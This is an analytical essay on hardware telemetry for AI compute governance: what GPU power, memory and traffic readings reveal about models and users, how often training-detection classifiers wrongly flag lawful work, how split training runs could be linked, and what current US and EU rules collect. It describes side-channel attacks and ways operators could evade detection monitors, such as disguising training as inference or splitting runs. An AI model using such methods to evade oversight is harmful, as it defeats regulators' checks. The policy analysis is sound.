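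Totals of the expert choices may still reveal a text's subject, even though they omit much of the text itself. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that processes DNA. A simple classifier used only the number of tokens each expert received over a stretch of 1,024, without their order, to predict which of 16 groups of organisms the DNA came from. It was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and was more accurate on longer stretches.

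*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It proposes that regulators use such totals to detect harmful prompts without reading them. A profiler counts the threads, or small units of work, that the chip launches for each expert while the model reads a prompt. To test whether this scheme protects privacy, the researchers wrote medical prompts based on synthetic clinical notes, then trained a model to reconstruct the prompts from the counts. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals, and none contained the correct name, date, age or diagnosis. A language model checked 54 of them for the same facts in different words and found none.

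They also tried to infer general attributes. A classifier seemed able to tell whether a prompt described a severe or recent illness, but it could no longer do so when they tested it on types of medical request it had not seen in training. It had probably learned the types of request instead of the illness. It could still recognise prompts about cancer in the same test, scoring 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the signal was too weak to rely on for an individual. When the classifier was at least 90% confident that a prompt was about cancer, it was right only about half the time.

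The result is reassuring about exact text, although it shows only that this attempt at reconstruction failed. It is less reassuring about subject matter, because the system is designed to infer something about what the user wrote. The system scored above 0.91 on the same scale for kinds of harmful prompt it had not seen in training. Lv and colleagues built the test by pairing each harmful prompt with an innocent one that had the same structure but different key words, so the counts must have reflected those words to some extent. A regulator who obtained such counts for one purpose could train a new classifier on them for another.

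*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chip's total power draw alone can reveal something about a user. Some newer language models compress part of a conversation into a fixed-size set of numbers, called recurrent state, instead of storing an entry for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, this state affects which experts handle later tokens. A user's earlier messages can therefore change how long the chip takes to process a later request, even one that contains nothing private, and the power draw shows when the work ends.

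Fu and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia A100, with the model in one partition and an observer who had an ordinary account on the host computer. The observer read the power of the whole chip every 20 milliseconds and used the readings to estimate the ages of 60 people in a collection of synthetic authors and comments. The estimates were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time.

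In that run, the researchers kept everything in the session public except the recurrent state, to prove that the state was the source of the leak. They then did a more realistic run, in which a service stored each user's complete session, as a commercial assistant might. The average error rose to 9.6 years, which was still about 15% lower than the error from guessing the median.

The observer had a lot of help in both runs. It knew which model was running and had already studied people of known ages. It could compare each user's session with public reference sessions and calibrate its measurements during the same run. The service or test program also had to process the same public requests repeatedly in addition to each user's session, and the first run took more than five minutes of scheduled time per person. The experiment shows that power measurements can reveal a personal attribute, but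 it is far from showing that someone could profile the customers of a busy chatbot.

### Nvidia's advice

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia before publication. Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as partitioned chips and confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that even the cloud company cannot read it. It also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Miao and colleagues had reported theirs in February 2024, and Nvidia acknowledged receiving them.

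The advice protects only customers whose provider follows it. On the A100 that Fu and colleagues used, a program without administrator rights in one of the chip's partitions could still read the whole chip's power draw. Linux restricted access to an openly readable processor power counter after researchers used it to recover encryption keys. On the computer used in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool*, an ordinary user could not read the processor's energy counters but could still read the temperature, clock speed and graphics-chip telemetry.

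Nvidia was concerned that one customer could spy on another, which a provider can address by restricting who reads the sensors. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend this, suggesting that ordinary users see only utilisation and memory use. These restrictions don't limit the data available to a monitor, which needs privileged access to work. Disabling the telemetry would protect the customer from both other customers and the monitor, but it would leave a monitor based on NVML without data. Still, Nvidia's advice is hard to reconcile with the view that power and temperature readings are harmless because they contain no code or data.

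### What one reading a second would still show

The studies took readings at such different speeds, and with such different access, that their accuracy figures cannot be compared. Most relied on faster readings than Rahman and Tajdari's monitor would take, or on signals it would not read.

| Study | Signal | How often the observer read it | What the observer inferred | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
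| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Chip power and temperature | About 7 times a second | Model family, 89% on average for language models; number of heads or layers | Known public models; two-minute recordings |
| Miao and colleagues | PCIe traffic | 50 times a second | Which of 12 language models, 93.75% | Model moving weights on and off the chip |
| Fu and colleagues | Power of the whole chip | 50 times a second | User's age, with an average error of 7.8 or 9.6 years against 11.3 for the median | Synthetic users; known model; repeated requests; calibration |
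| Lv and colleagues | Threads launched for each expert | A total for each prompt | No exact text; a weak sign of cancer-related prompts | Profiler; synthetic medical prompts |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | Expert choices | Every token | 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages | Complete list of choices already in hand; same model |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field at the power cable | Separate sensor | Structure of the network | Sensor near the cable |
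| Xiao and colleagues | Electromagnetic emissions | Separate sensor | Network settings, 94.0% | Consumer chips; up to 6 metres away |

A monitor that takes one reading a second could probably still recognise known models. The differences that Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in power and temperature lasted for the whole two minutes, so a slower monitor would detect them too. Their faster readings may also have added little. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), NVML's power reading is an average over one second, which hides short bursts of work. If the A40 averages its power in the same way, reading it seven times a second mostly produces overlapping averages. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at one reading a second, so this remains an inference.

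Rahman and Tajdari's monitor would also record how much memory is in use, which Chaudhuri and colleagues did not need. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total memory in use across a group of chips would reveal the model's approximate size. Software that reserves nearly all the memory in advance would hide that size. Memory use is one of the two readings that Chaudhuri and colleagues would leave visible to ordinary users, so even their safer set of counters could reveal something about a model.

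A verifier would have other advantages over the hypothetical spy. It could take readings from every chip for weeks and collect its own labelled recordings, some of which a signature check would supply automatically. Those recordings would make it easier to recognise the same work later, including on another provider's chips if the signals transfer.

Rahman and Tajdari's second classifier separates training from inference. It ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use, which help distinguish one model from another, but the monitor can still collect them.

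The PCIe result only partly applies here. The monitor's counters include PCIe traffic, but one reading a second would blur most of the pattern that Miao and colleagues used. Those readings might still distinguish a model that constantly moves weights from one that doesn't, or a large model from a small one.

Text reconstruction does not carry over to the nine counters. If each counter could take a million different values, one second of readings could hold at most about 180 bits, less than the 206 bits that Nuriyev and Kulp estimated as the limit for the expert choices behind a single token. On a chip handling 1,000 tokens a second, that leaves less than a fifth of a bit per token, too little to recover ordinary text. In practice the readings would hold far less, because consecutive readings are similar and most of their variation is unrelated to the words.

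This argument doesn't rule out inferences about personal attributes, because an attribute such as an age group takes only a few bits. But the age experiment seems unlikely to work with a routine monitor. In a preliminary test, private history shifted the end of a batch of work by about a second on average, and telling people apart meant measuring even smaller differences. The observer also depended on repeated requests and reference sessions, which a passive monitor could not arrange. On a chip serving many people at once, one person's effect would be hard to isolate. The risk is greater on a small private system, such as a clinic's own server, where few people share a chip. The readings might at least show when someone was using the server.

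These conclusions apply only to slow counters. Adding more sources would make detection more reliable, and Rahman and Tajdari suggest detailed counters of processor activity, NVLink traffic and power readings from whole racks. They reason that a monitor with more readings can still do anything it could with the minimal ones. The same is true of someone trying to identify an operator's model. The probe Gargiulo and Kulp used to measure electrical current would collect far more data than NVML does. They tested only whether it could tell kinds of work apart, but they have released the recordings, so other researchers could try to identify the model from the same five seconds of current.

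### What months of readings could show

Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded for two minutes at a time, and Fu and colleagues for about half a minute, but a governance monitor might run for years. None of these studies tested what a long record reveals, so what follows is reasoning from how the counters work and what the classifiers can already do.

The scale of a training run would probably be the easiest thing to estimate. Chips working on the same run tend to start, pause and stop together, so someone with records from a whole data centre could group and count them. Suppose 10,000 H100s trained together for 50 days. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, the run could have used at most 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure would be lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. Even a rough range, though, would reveal something that leading laboratories increasingly withhold.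 A regulator enforcing a compute threshold has a legitimate need to know whether a run crossed it, but not necessarily to know the run's total or the totals of all the smaller runs.

The classifier's own output would show the schedule. A series of short jobs followed by a long one on many more chips might mean that a laboratory has finished its experiments and started on its next model. A competitor who knew how long the previous models took to train could estimate when to expect it. Shorter cycles might also be visible. Miao and colleagues found that they could measure how long an image model took to go through its training data once, because the developer tested the model each time it finished the data. Testing involves no backward pass, so the chip decoded images faster during tests. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters do not include the image decoder, but their classifier is designed to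 detect when backward passes stop. If a test lasts longer than a window, the classifier might label it "inference", and the gaps between such labels would show how often the developer tests its model.

Failed runs are harder to identify. A crash would probably stop many chips almost at once and empty their memory, which would fill again when the job restarted. One of Rahman and Tajdari's features already measures how much memory a job takes up in its first 30 seconds, so a monitor designed to recognise new jobs could probably count restarts. A rival might infer from frequent restarts that a laboratory is having trouble with its equipment. But the counters don't measure whether a model is learning well. A run that ends after nine days and never resumes may be a failure, a successful small experiment or a job that has moved to another data centre. Someone who knew the laboratory's usual habits,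 or could match the dates with its public announcements, would be more likely to know which.

For companies that never train a model, months of readings would mostly reveal business patterns, including how much spare capacity they keep. A compute provider can already see much of this for its own customers, but a verifier that collected records from several providers could also compare competitors, including customers who had split their work among providers so that none could see all of it.

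Mistaken inferences could also cause harm. A company whose chips sit idle for a week may have lost a customer, or it may be replacing faulty equipment. An investor who obtained the record could easily guess wrong, and the company might have to disclose more about its business to correct the mistake.

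## How often would lawful operators be flagged?

The monitor can also mistake lawful work for hidden training, and the operator may then have to explain that work to a regulator. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often this would happen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power readings. Several papers have since provided figures, mostly from small tests.

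### Few hidden runs among many lawful jobs

Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier flags 98.90% of training (its recall) and 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). Suppose a regulator uses it to check 100,000 jobs that involve no training and 10 hidden training runs, with one verdict for each. It would flag about 3,060 of the jobs without training and probably all 10 hidden runs, so only about one flag in 310 would be correct.

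Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of all jobs that are hidden training. When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are wrong. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.39% of flags were right, but that figure implies that about 54% of their test data was training. Nobody knows how many hidden runs a real regulator would face. If there were 100 instead of 10, about one flag in 32 would be right.

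The example also uses 3.06% as a rate per job, but Rahman and Tajdari calculated it per 30-second window, from 26,496 windows. An hour-long job contains 120 windows, or more if they overlap. If errors were independent across windows, the chance of at least one false flag in that hour would be 1 − 0.9694¹²⁰, or about 98%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every flagged window would then raise a false alarm for nearly every lawful job of that length.

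False flags probably wouldn't be spread randomly across programs, because a program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. A few programs could then account for most of the false flags, so the regulator would repeatedly contact the same few operators and never contact most others.

Rahman and Tajdari also report that the classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised work when its examples covered all nine of their chip models. That is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-positive rate. The disguised runs may explain the difference, because a classifier that has learned to recognise training disguised as inference may start to mistake real inference for training. Even a perfect score would not rule out false flags, though. They made 537 runs that involved no training, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.56% of such runs would still have a 5% chance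 of getting all 537 right. At that rate, 100,000 jobs without training would produce about 560 false flags.

### Moving the threshold

Whoever runs the monitor can trade missed runs against false flags by moving the classifier's threshold. Rahman and Tajdari give error rates for only one threshold, so the other rows in this table use invented rates to show the effect of moving it in the same example.

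| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hidden runs caught, of 10 | False flags, of 100,000 jobs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (invented) | 99.9% | 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Published | 98.9% | 3.06% | 10 | 3,060 | 1 in 310 |
| High (invented) | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 1 in 14 |
| Very high (invented) | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |

Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to choose a low threshold and providers a high one. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, favor a low threshold because they would rather have some unneeded inspections than miss a run. They assume that false flags are a small burden because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

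For half the flags to be correct at the published recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, some 300 times lower than it is now. Showing that a classifier had reached that rate would take about 30,000 independent lawful jobs without a false flag, far more than any test has included.

### False alarms on lawful work

Kimpson also counted false alarms during his day-long test of a signature check and a classifier on one chip, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

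| Work on the chip | Hours | Signature check: alarms (upper bound per hour) | Classifier: alarms (upper bound per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared decoding | 0.475 | 0 (6.3) | 3 (16.3) |
| Idle, also declared | 8.35 | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.4) |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | 4 (9.6) | 0 (3.2) |

The signature check raised one alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work. This offers limited reassurance because the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Decoding answers matters most to a company serving a model, and Kimpson had only 28 minutes of it. The check raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. The day's recordings contained no declared prefill, the reading of prompts.

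A rate that sounds low for one chip may be unmanageable for a data centre. One alarm in 8.35 idle hours is nearly three a day per chip, so 10,000 idle chips would produce almost 29,000 alarms a day. That estimate rests on a single alarm, so the real number could be far lower or several times higher. Still, no inspectorate could follow up alarms chip by chip at anything like that rate.

Alarm counts can also mislead because they leave out how long alarms last. The signature check raised only four alarms on undeclared non-AI work, but together they lasted almost all of the 57 minutes. Undeclared work would be routine at a university or a cloud company whose users choose their own software.

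False alarms also depend on when the verifier makes its reference recordings. When Kimpson based a reference on about four minutes of decoding from a single day, the check flagged 29% of the decoding he recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Even with the full reference, an operator's false alarm rate could rise sharply overnight without the operator changing anything. The check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next.

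Training a classifier to detect disguised AI training can make it flag more lawful work. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recipe and current recordings, one trained only on ordinary work and the other also on disguised training. On Kimpson's own recordings, the first classifier missed every window of one hidden training run, which the second detected. But the second also labelled 100% of the declared prefill as training, compared with 2.4% for the first.

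The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because there were only 170 prefill windows, all from one run, and Kimpson's rebuilt version was less accurate than the original on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data (91% against 97%). It is more worrying that the overall average hid the error. Kimpson required each classifier to flag no more than 20% of declared work overall, and the hardened one passed with 16.7% because there were five times as many decoding windows as prefill windows. Some operators devote whole pools of servers to prefill. This classifier would have flagged them all the time, so an average false-positive rate is almost useless for estimating their risk.

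### Waiting for more evidence

Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged at least three of five consecutive windows. If Rahman and Tajdari's false flags occurred independently, such a rule would cut the false-positive rate from 3.06% of windows to about 0.03% of five-window groups. It would hardly affect detection, because a classifier that recognises 98.9% of training windows will almost never miss three out of five.

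Errors in neighbouring windows are correlated, because the windows overlap and a lawful program that looks like training usually keeps looking like it. Requiring several flagged windows before raising an alarm removes brief errors, such as those at the start of a job, but it doesn't help if the classifier flags all prefill. The exact rule made little difference in Kimpson's recordings. Rules requiring anywhere from two flagged windows in three to five in five all detected the 188 hidden training episodes he scored, with at most two alarms on decoding and four on idle time.

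Kimpson and colleagues use a more formal version in their simulations of a whole data centre's power draw. They judge each five-minute window separately and accept a 1% chance of a false alarm in each. With 288 windows a day, a lawful facility would average nearly three false alarms a day if each one counted by itself. Instead, they give each window an evidence value by comparing its score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. If a share *p* of those score at least as high, the value is 1/(2√*p*), which is 5 when *p* is 1% and about 0.7 when *p* is 50%.

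The monitor multiplies the values together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at the 1% level would be enough. At a lawful facility the values average about one, so the product has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In simulations, 3 out of 2,000 lawful facilities set off a false alarm during a day, which is consistent with the theory. The test still caught 87% of runs within a day when the operator used the most effective disguise found.

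Judging whole buildings also reduces the number of judgments a regulator has to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways to verify an international AI agreement, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s use. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, a regulator could expect one false alarm or none. Smaller data centres are much harder to pick out, because the same estimate puts 10,000 to 30,000 of them above 0.1 megawatts, and hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses have steady loads similar to those of data centres.

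The one-in-1,000 guarantee assumes that a lawful facility's false alarms are independent from one window to the next, and it doesn't cover lawful work with a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues give several examples, including large batches of inference run overnight or between other jobs, and servers dedicated to prefill. They also saw a regular pulse from an A100 chip's power-management system whenever the chip's load varied. They suggest that the verifier keep a list of harmless rhythms for each facility. Building the list requires access to the facility's hardware, and an operator that knows the list could time its training to match one of those rhythms.

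### When the verdict is right and the operator is lawful

Most training breaks no rule. Companies adapt existing models to their own products, students train small ones, and large developers run many experiments below any threshold. If the earlier example also included 5,000 lawful training jobs, a classifier that identified training perfectly would flag 5,010 jobs. Only the 10 hidden runs, or one flagged job in 501, would be violations.

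To find restricted training, the regulator needs to know how large a run is and whether anyone has declared it. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method would also detect permitted fine-tuning or small training runs. They add that identifying which run a signal came from, and how large that run is, requires separate energy measurements.

A run at the former American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, assuming it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 40% of its full speed. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for some 290 days. A flag on a 30-second window on one chip covers about one eight-billionth of the run.

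Checking only large jobs can protect lawful operators from false flags. A provider knows from its bills how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, so it could ignore every job too small to matter. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 non-training jobs in the first example were large enough to check, the classifier would produce about 31 false flags along with the 10 true ones, and roughly one flag in four would be right. Screening by size would help more than any plausible improvement in the classifier.

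Operators just under the threshold could still be flagged, because a monitor can only estimate the size of a run. A forum post, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, describes an estimator with a median error of 10.4% on runs it had not seen. An error of that size could make a lawful run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like a violation. When the estimator's creator tried to fool it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. A regulator who allowed for such underestimates by investigating every run estimated at more than 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would flag many more lawful runs.

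### Linking jobs to find split runs

A developer could evade a size filter by splitting a run into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes an example from a June 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, which models the contest between a regulator and an evader. BLOOM, an openly available language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its developers could in theory have hidden the run as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. At the useful speed above, each job would occupy 100 chips for about three days, which is an ordinary amount of computing for a business. Based on its model, RAND recommends combining compute-based detection with other measures, such as checking who the customers are. A regulator that only counted operations would either miss the smaller jobs or have to examine a great many lawful jobs of the same size.

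Seferis and Fist propose a way to link the pieces of a training run that has been split up. For each job, the provider calculates how many operations the rented chips could perform in total, how many they could perform per second, and how fast the links between the servers are. A job that exceeds the limit on any one of these measures counts as "potentially training", and one that exceeds all three limits counts as "training". For a rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ on total operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 12 days. None of these measurements depends on what the chips are calculating, so a large enough climate simulation would count as training.

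The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period, combining jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It labels a customer "to-be-inspected" if the total number of operations passes the legal threshold or the combined speed is too high, and "benign" otherwise. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a leading model under it would take at least three or four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit is roughly 800 to 1,060 H100s at full speed. Taken literally, the procedure would lead to an inspection of any customer that rented 1,100 H100s, even for an afternoon. They argue that false flags would impose little burden, but this assumes that only a few companies would ever receive one. Many more companies can rent 1,100 chips for an afternoon than can pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

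Linking jobs reduces customers' privacy even if it never produces a false flag. To add up a customer's work, someone has to know which jobs belong to that customer and keep the records long enough to catch a run that a developer has spread over months or years. Those records form a history of the customer's computing, which no single power reading contains. Seferis and Fist would rely on identity checks that include names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already recommended that the US government require such checks.

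Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers when providers share records. That would help hide customers' identities from a casual reader. But each customer would need the same identifier at every provider so that their jobs could be added up, which means anyone who recognised one entry would have the customer's whole history. For example, a competitor could recognise an entry by matching a model's release date to the large job that ended shortly before it.

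Jobs that run in parallel require another kind of data, because the traffic between them may be the only sign that they belong together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers look at how much data a group of chips exchanges with the outside and at the internet addresses involved. Records of who communicates with whom can reveal partners, customers and office locations, and they may still not be enough to link the jobs. INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen that interval to hide the pattern. Seferis and Fist would treat any apparent training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, so a lawful project of this kind would be an obvious candidate for inspection.

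Some proposals explicitly cover lawful work. GovAI's export-control paper *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring compute use below the reporting threshold, partly to spot customers who split their work to avoid reporting. This reasoning sets no lower limit on monitoring, because customers can always split their work into smaller pieces.

How much account linking is worthwhile depends on how easily a developer could split up a training run. Heim and colleagues point out that a single provider can detect a run split among its own data centres fairly easily, since it already sees all of them. Comparing customers across providers requires them to exchange commercially sensitive information and may raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues argue that hiding a leading run takes more than ten large providers, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer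 than ten exist. If both are right, linking accounts within each provider would catch most attempts, and a shared database of everyone's customers would add little protection for a large loss of privacy. Training methods that need less communication, and rules with lower thresholds, would both weaken that conclusion.

### After the alarm

An alarm starts an inquiry, which may reveal far more than the telemetry did. The regulator or provider would probably begin by asking the operator what the job was, and even a short answer could disclose an unannounced product or a client's name. If the answer was unconvincing, they would then request records, such as job logs, code or the training transcripts that Shavit proposed. The last step would be an on-site inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as possible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. A regulator's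 powers at each step would depend on the law it was acting under.

The telemetry can rarely clear the operator, because it is what raised the suspicion. Someone has to look at the content that the monitor was designed to avoid. A company accused of hidden training could show its code or let inspectors rerun part of the job. A company flagged because of its prefill servers might have to produce logs of the requests they handled, which could contain its users' words, so a mistake about the company's chips could also compromise its users' privacy. If the company rents its chips, the provider usually doesn't have the code or data and has to ask the company for them, even though the two may be competitors.

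Suppose each of the 3,060 false flags in the first example took an official one working day to resolve. That would be about 14 years of work for one person, and the operators would have to spend time on it too. If one in ten flags required a records request, about 300 lawful operators would hand over confidential material so that the regulator could find 10 hidden runs. A provider facing that workload might suspend the customers its monitor flagged most often, who would tend to be those whose lawful work looked most like training.

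## What do current rules and tools collect?

Governments collect three kinds of data: where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes. The first two dominate American policy because it mainly aims to keep China from getting or using advanced chips. No American or European rule in force in December 2026 requires anyone to run a classifier that detects training. The table sorts the main measures, including two that never took effect or have lapsed.

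| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Where the chip is | Who uses it | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Rescinded January 2025 | Sites of very large clusters | Developer or cluster owner | Large training runs, as declared |
| Customer-identification proposal (US) | Proposed January 2024 | Nothing | Foreign cloud customers | Some large training runs, if the provider knew of them |
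| AI Act (EU) | In force | Nothing | Developer of the model | Compute used in training, as declared |
| Remote access rule (US) | In force since 19 November 2026 | Destination of some shipments | Customers and their owners | Usually nothing; sometimes a declared purpose |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Bill introduced May 2025 | Location of exported chips | Current user | Nothing |
| Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia) | Company requirement announced 30 November 2026 | Location of each chip | Identity of the hardware | Power, utilisation and other telemetry |

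### Rules that rely on declarations

Executive Order 14110 came closest to creating a general reporting duty in the United States. Developers planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security, who held its weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed, so almost no ordinary operator came near it. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but the order was rescinded before the proposal became final.

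The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have affected many more companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Most of this data concerned identity, and a customer renting one chip would have supplied the same details as one renting thousands. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's work that they knew could amount to training a large model useful for cyberattacks, but they would not have had to search their telemetry for it.

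The EU still relies on declarations. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer also keeps technical documentation of the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission therefore learns the total compute for a run, which most telemetry could not establish, but only from the company responsible. No third party has to monitor the chips. Under these provisions, a company that rents chips to run somebody else's model does not have to report how it uses them.

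Self-reporting protects lawful operators well because it leaves most of them alone. But a developer that wanted to hide a training run could just not notify the Commission. The Commission could then discover the omission only through other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account, a public release or a provider's records.

### The remote access rule

The newest American measure restricts who may use chips remotely. American export rules already limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department had treated such rentals as outside its export rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the department reaffirmed in 2014. The department reasoned that a company renting out computing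 capacity ships nothing to the customer.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, changed its policy in November 2026 by issuing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented on it. Reports give different dates for the rule because the bureau announced it in stages. It issued a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), on 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

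A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number, citing TechCrunch. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

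The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, no matter where the renting subsidiary is.

The bureau says it wants to stop such companies using American chips to train advanced models, but the threshold measures only the capacity a customer can reach. This means 800 chips answering users' questions count the same as 800 chips training a model. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take about 154 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. That rate is close to the speed limit Seferis and Fist proposed for catching split training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another client alert, calls the threshold notably low. It points out that the previous administration's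 AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed exports of more than twice as much capacity without a licence. That rule never came into effect, and the new rule rescinds it.

A data centre can check a capacity limit from its own allocation records without examining a customer's workload, which is an advantage for privacy. But it needs to know who the customer is, who owns the customer and sometimes whom the customer works for.

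#### What passes along the supply chain

Customers tell the data centre who owns them, the data centre passes evidence of its checks to its chip supplier, and the supplier keeps records that it can show the bureau. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects those records to cover whether restricted companies own or control the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier that can't get this information is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

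Suppose a data centre in Norway wants another thousand chips, and all its customers are Norwegian. It must still satisfy its supplier that they are, and it can't identify a Chinese-owned customer without asking every customer the same questions. The supplier might accept a summary of the checks instead of a customer list, but the presumption gives it a reason to ask for more, because accepting too little risks a penalty while asking for too much risks only annoying a buyer. The data centre might then give its client list to a company that also supplies its competitors. A legal duty of confidentiality may not help, since WilmerHale notes that the presumption covers a data centre that is "unable to provide" enough information as well as one that declines.

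These checks continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts giving a restricted company access above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres already providing such access must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication.

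The rule also counts capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as one. An operator with several sites therefore has to add up each customer's allocation across them, though it isn't entirely clear whose capacity counts. WilmerHale describes the count as covering restricted companies' access, while Katten advises tracking the total for each customer group. A cautious operator would keep both totals. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve restricted companies from the rest, which could also keep other customers out of the calculation.

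#### When the purpose of the work matters

In two situations, the rule concerns what customers do as well as who they are. In the first, a customer outside the restricted countries trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. A Singaporean consultancy that adapts a model for a Chinese retailer may be acting lawfully, but its provider now has a reason to ask who the client is. Katten recommends that data centres obtain statements from customers about their intended uses, including model training, and include rights of audit, suspension and termination in their contracts. The law does not spell out those clauses, but they may affect customers more than the rule does, because an audit can expose far more than an ownership check.

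The second is an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, such as the software a shop or social network uses to suggest products and posts. The data centre must provide the computing exclusively for that purpose, and the supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much capacity it receives and what checks the parties made. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. A company that uses the exclusion therefore gives up some information about its work, but the rule contains no technical test to confirm that the computing is used only for recommendations. Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction under which operators serving recommender systems would need a licence after 90 days anyway, and it advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before they rely on it.

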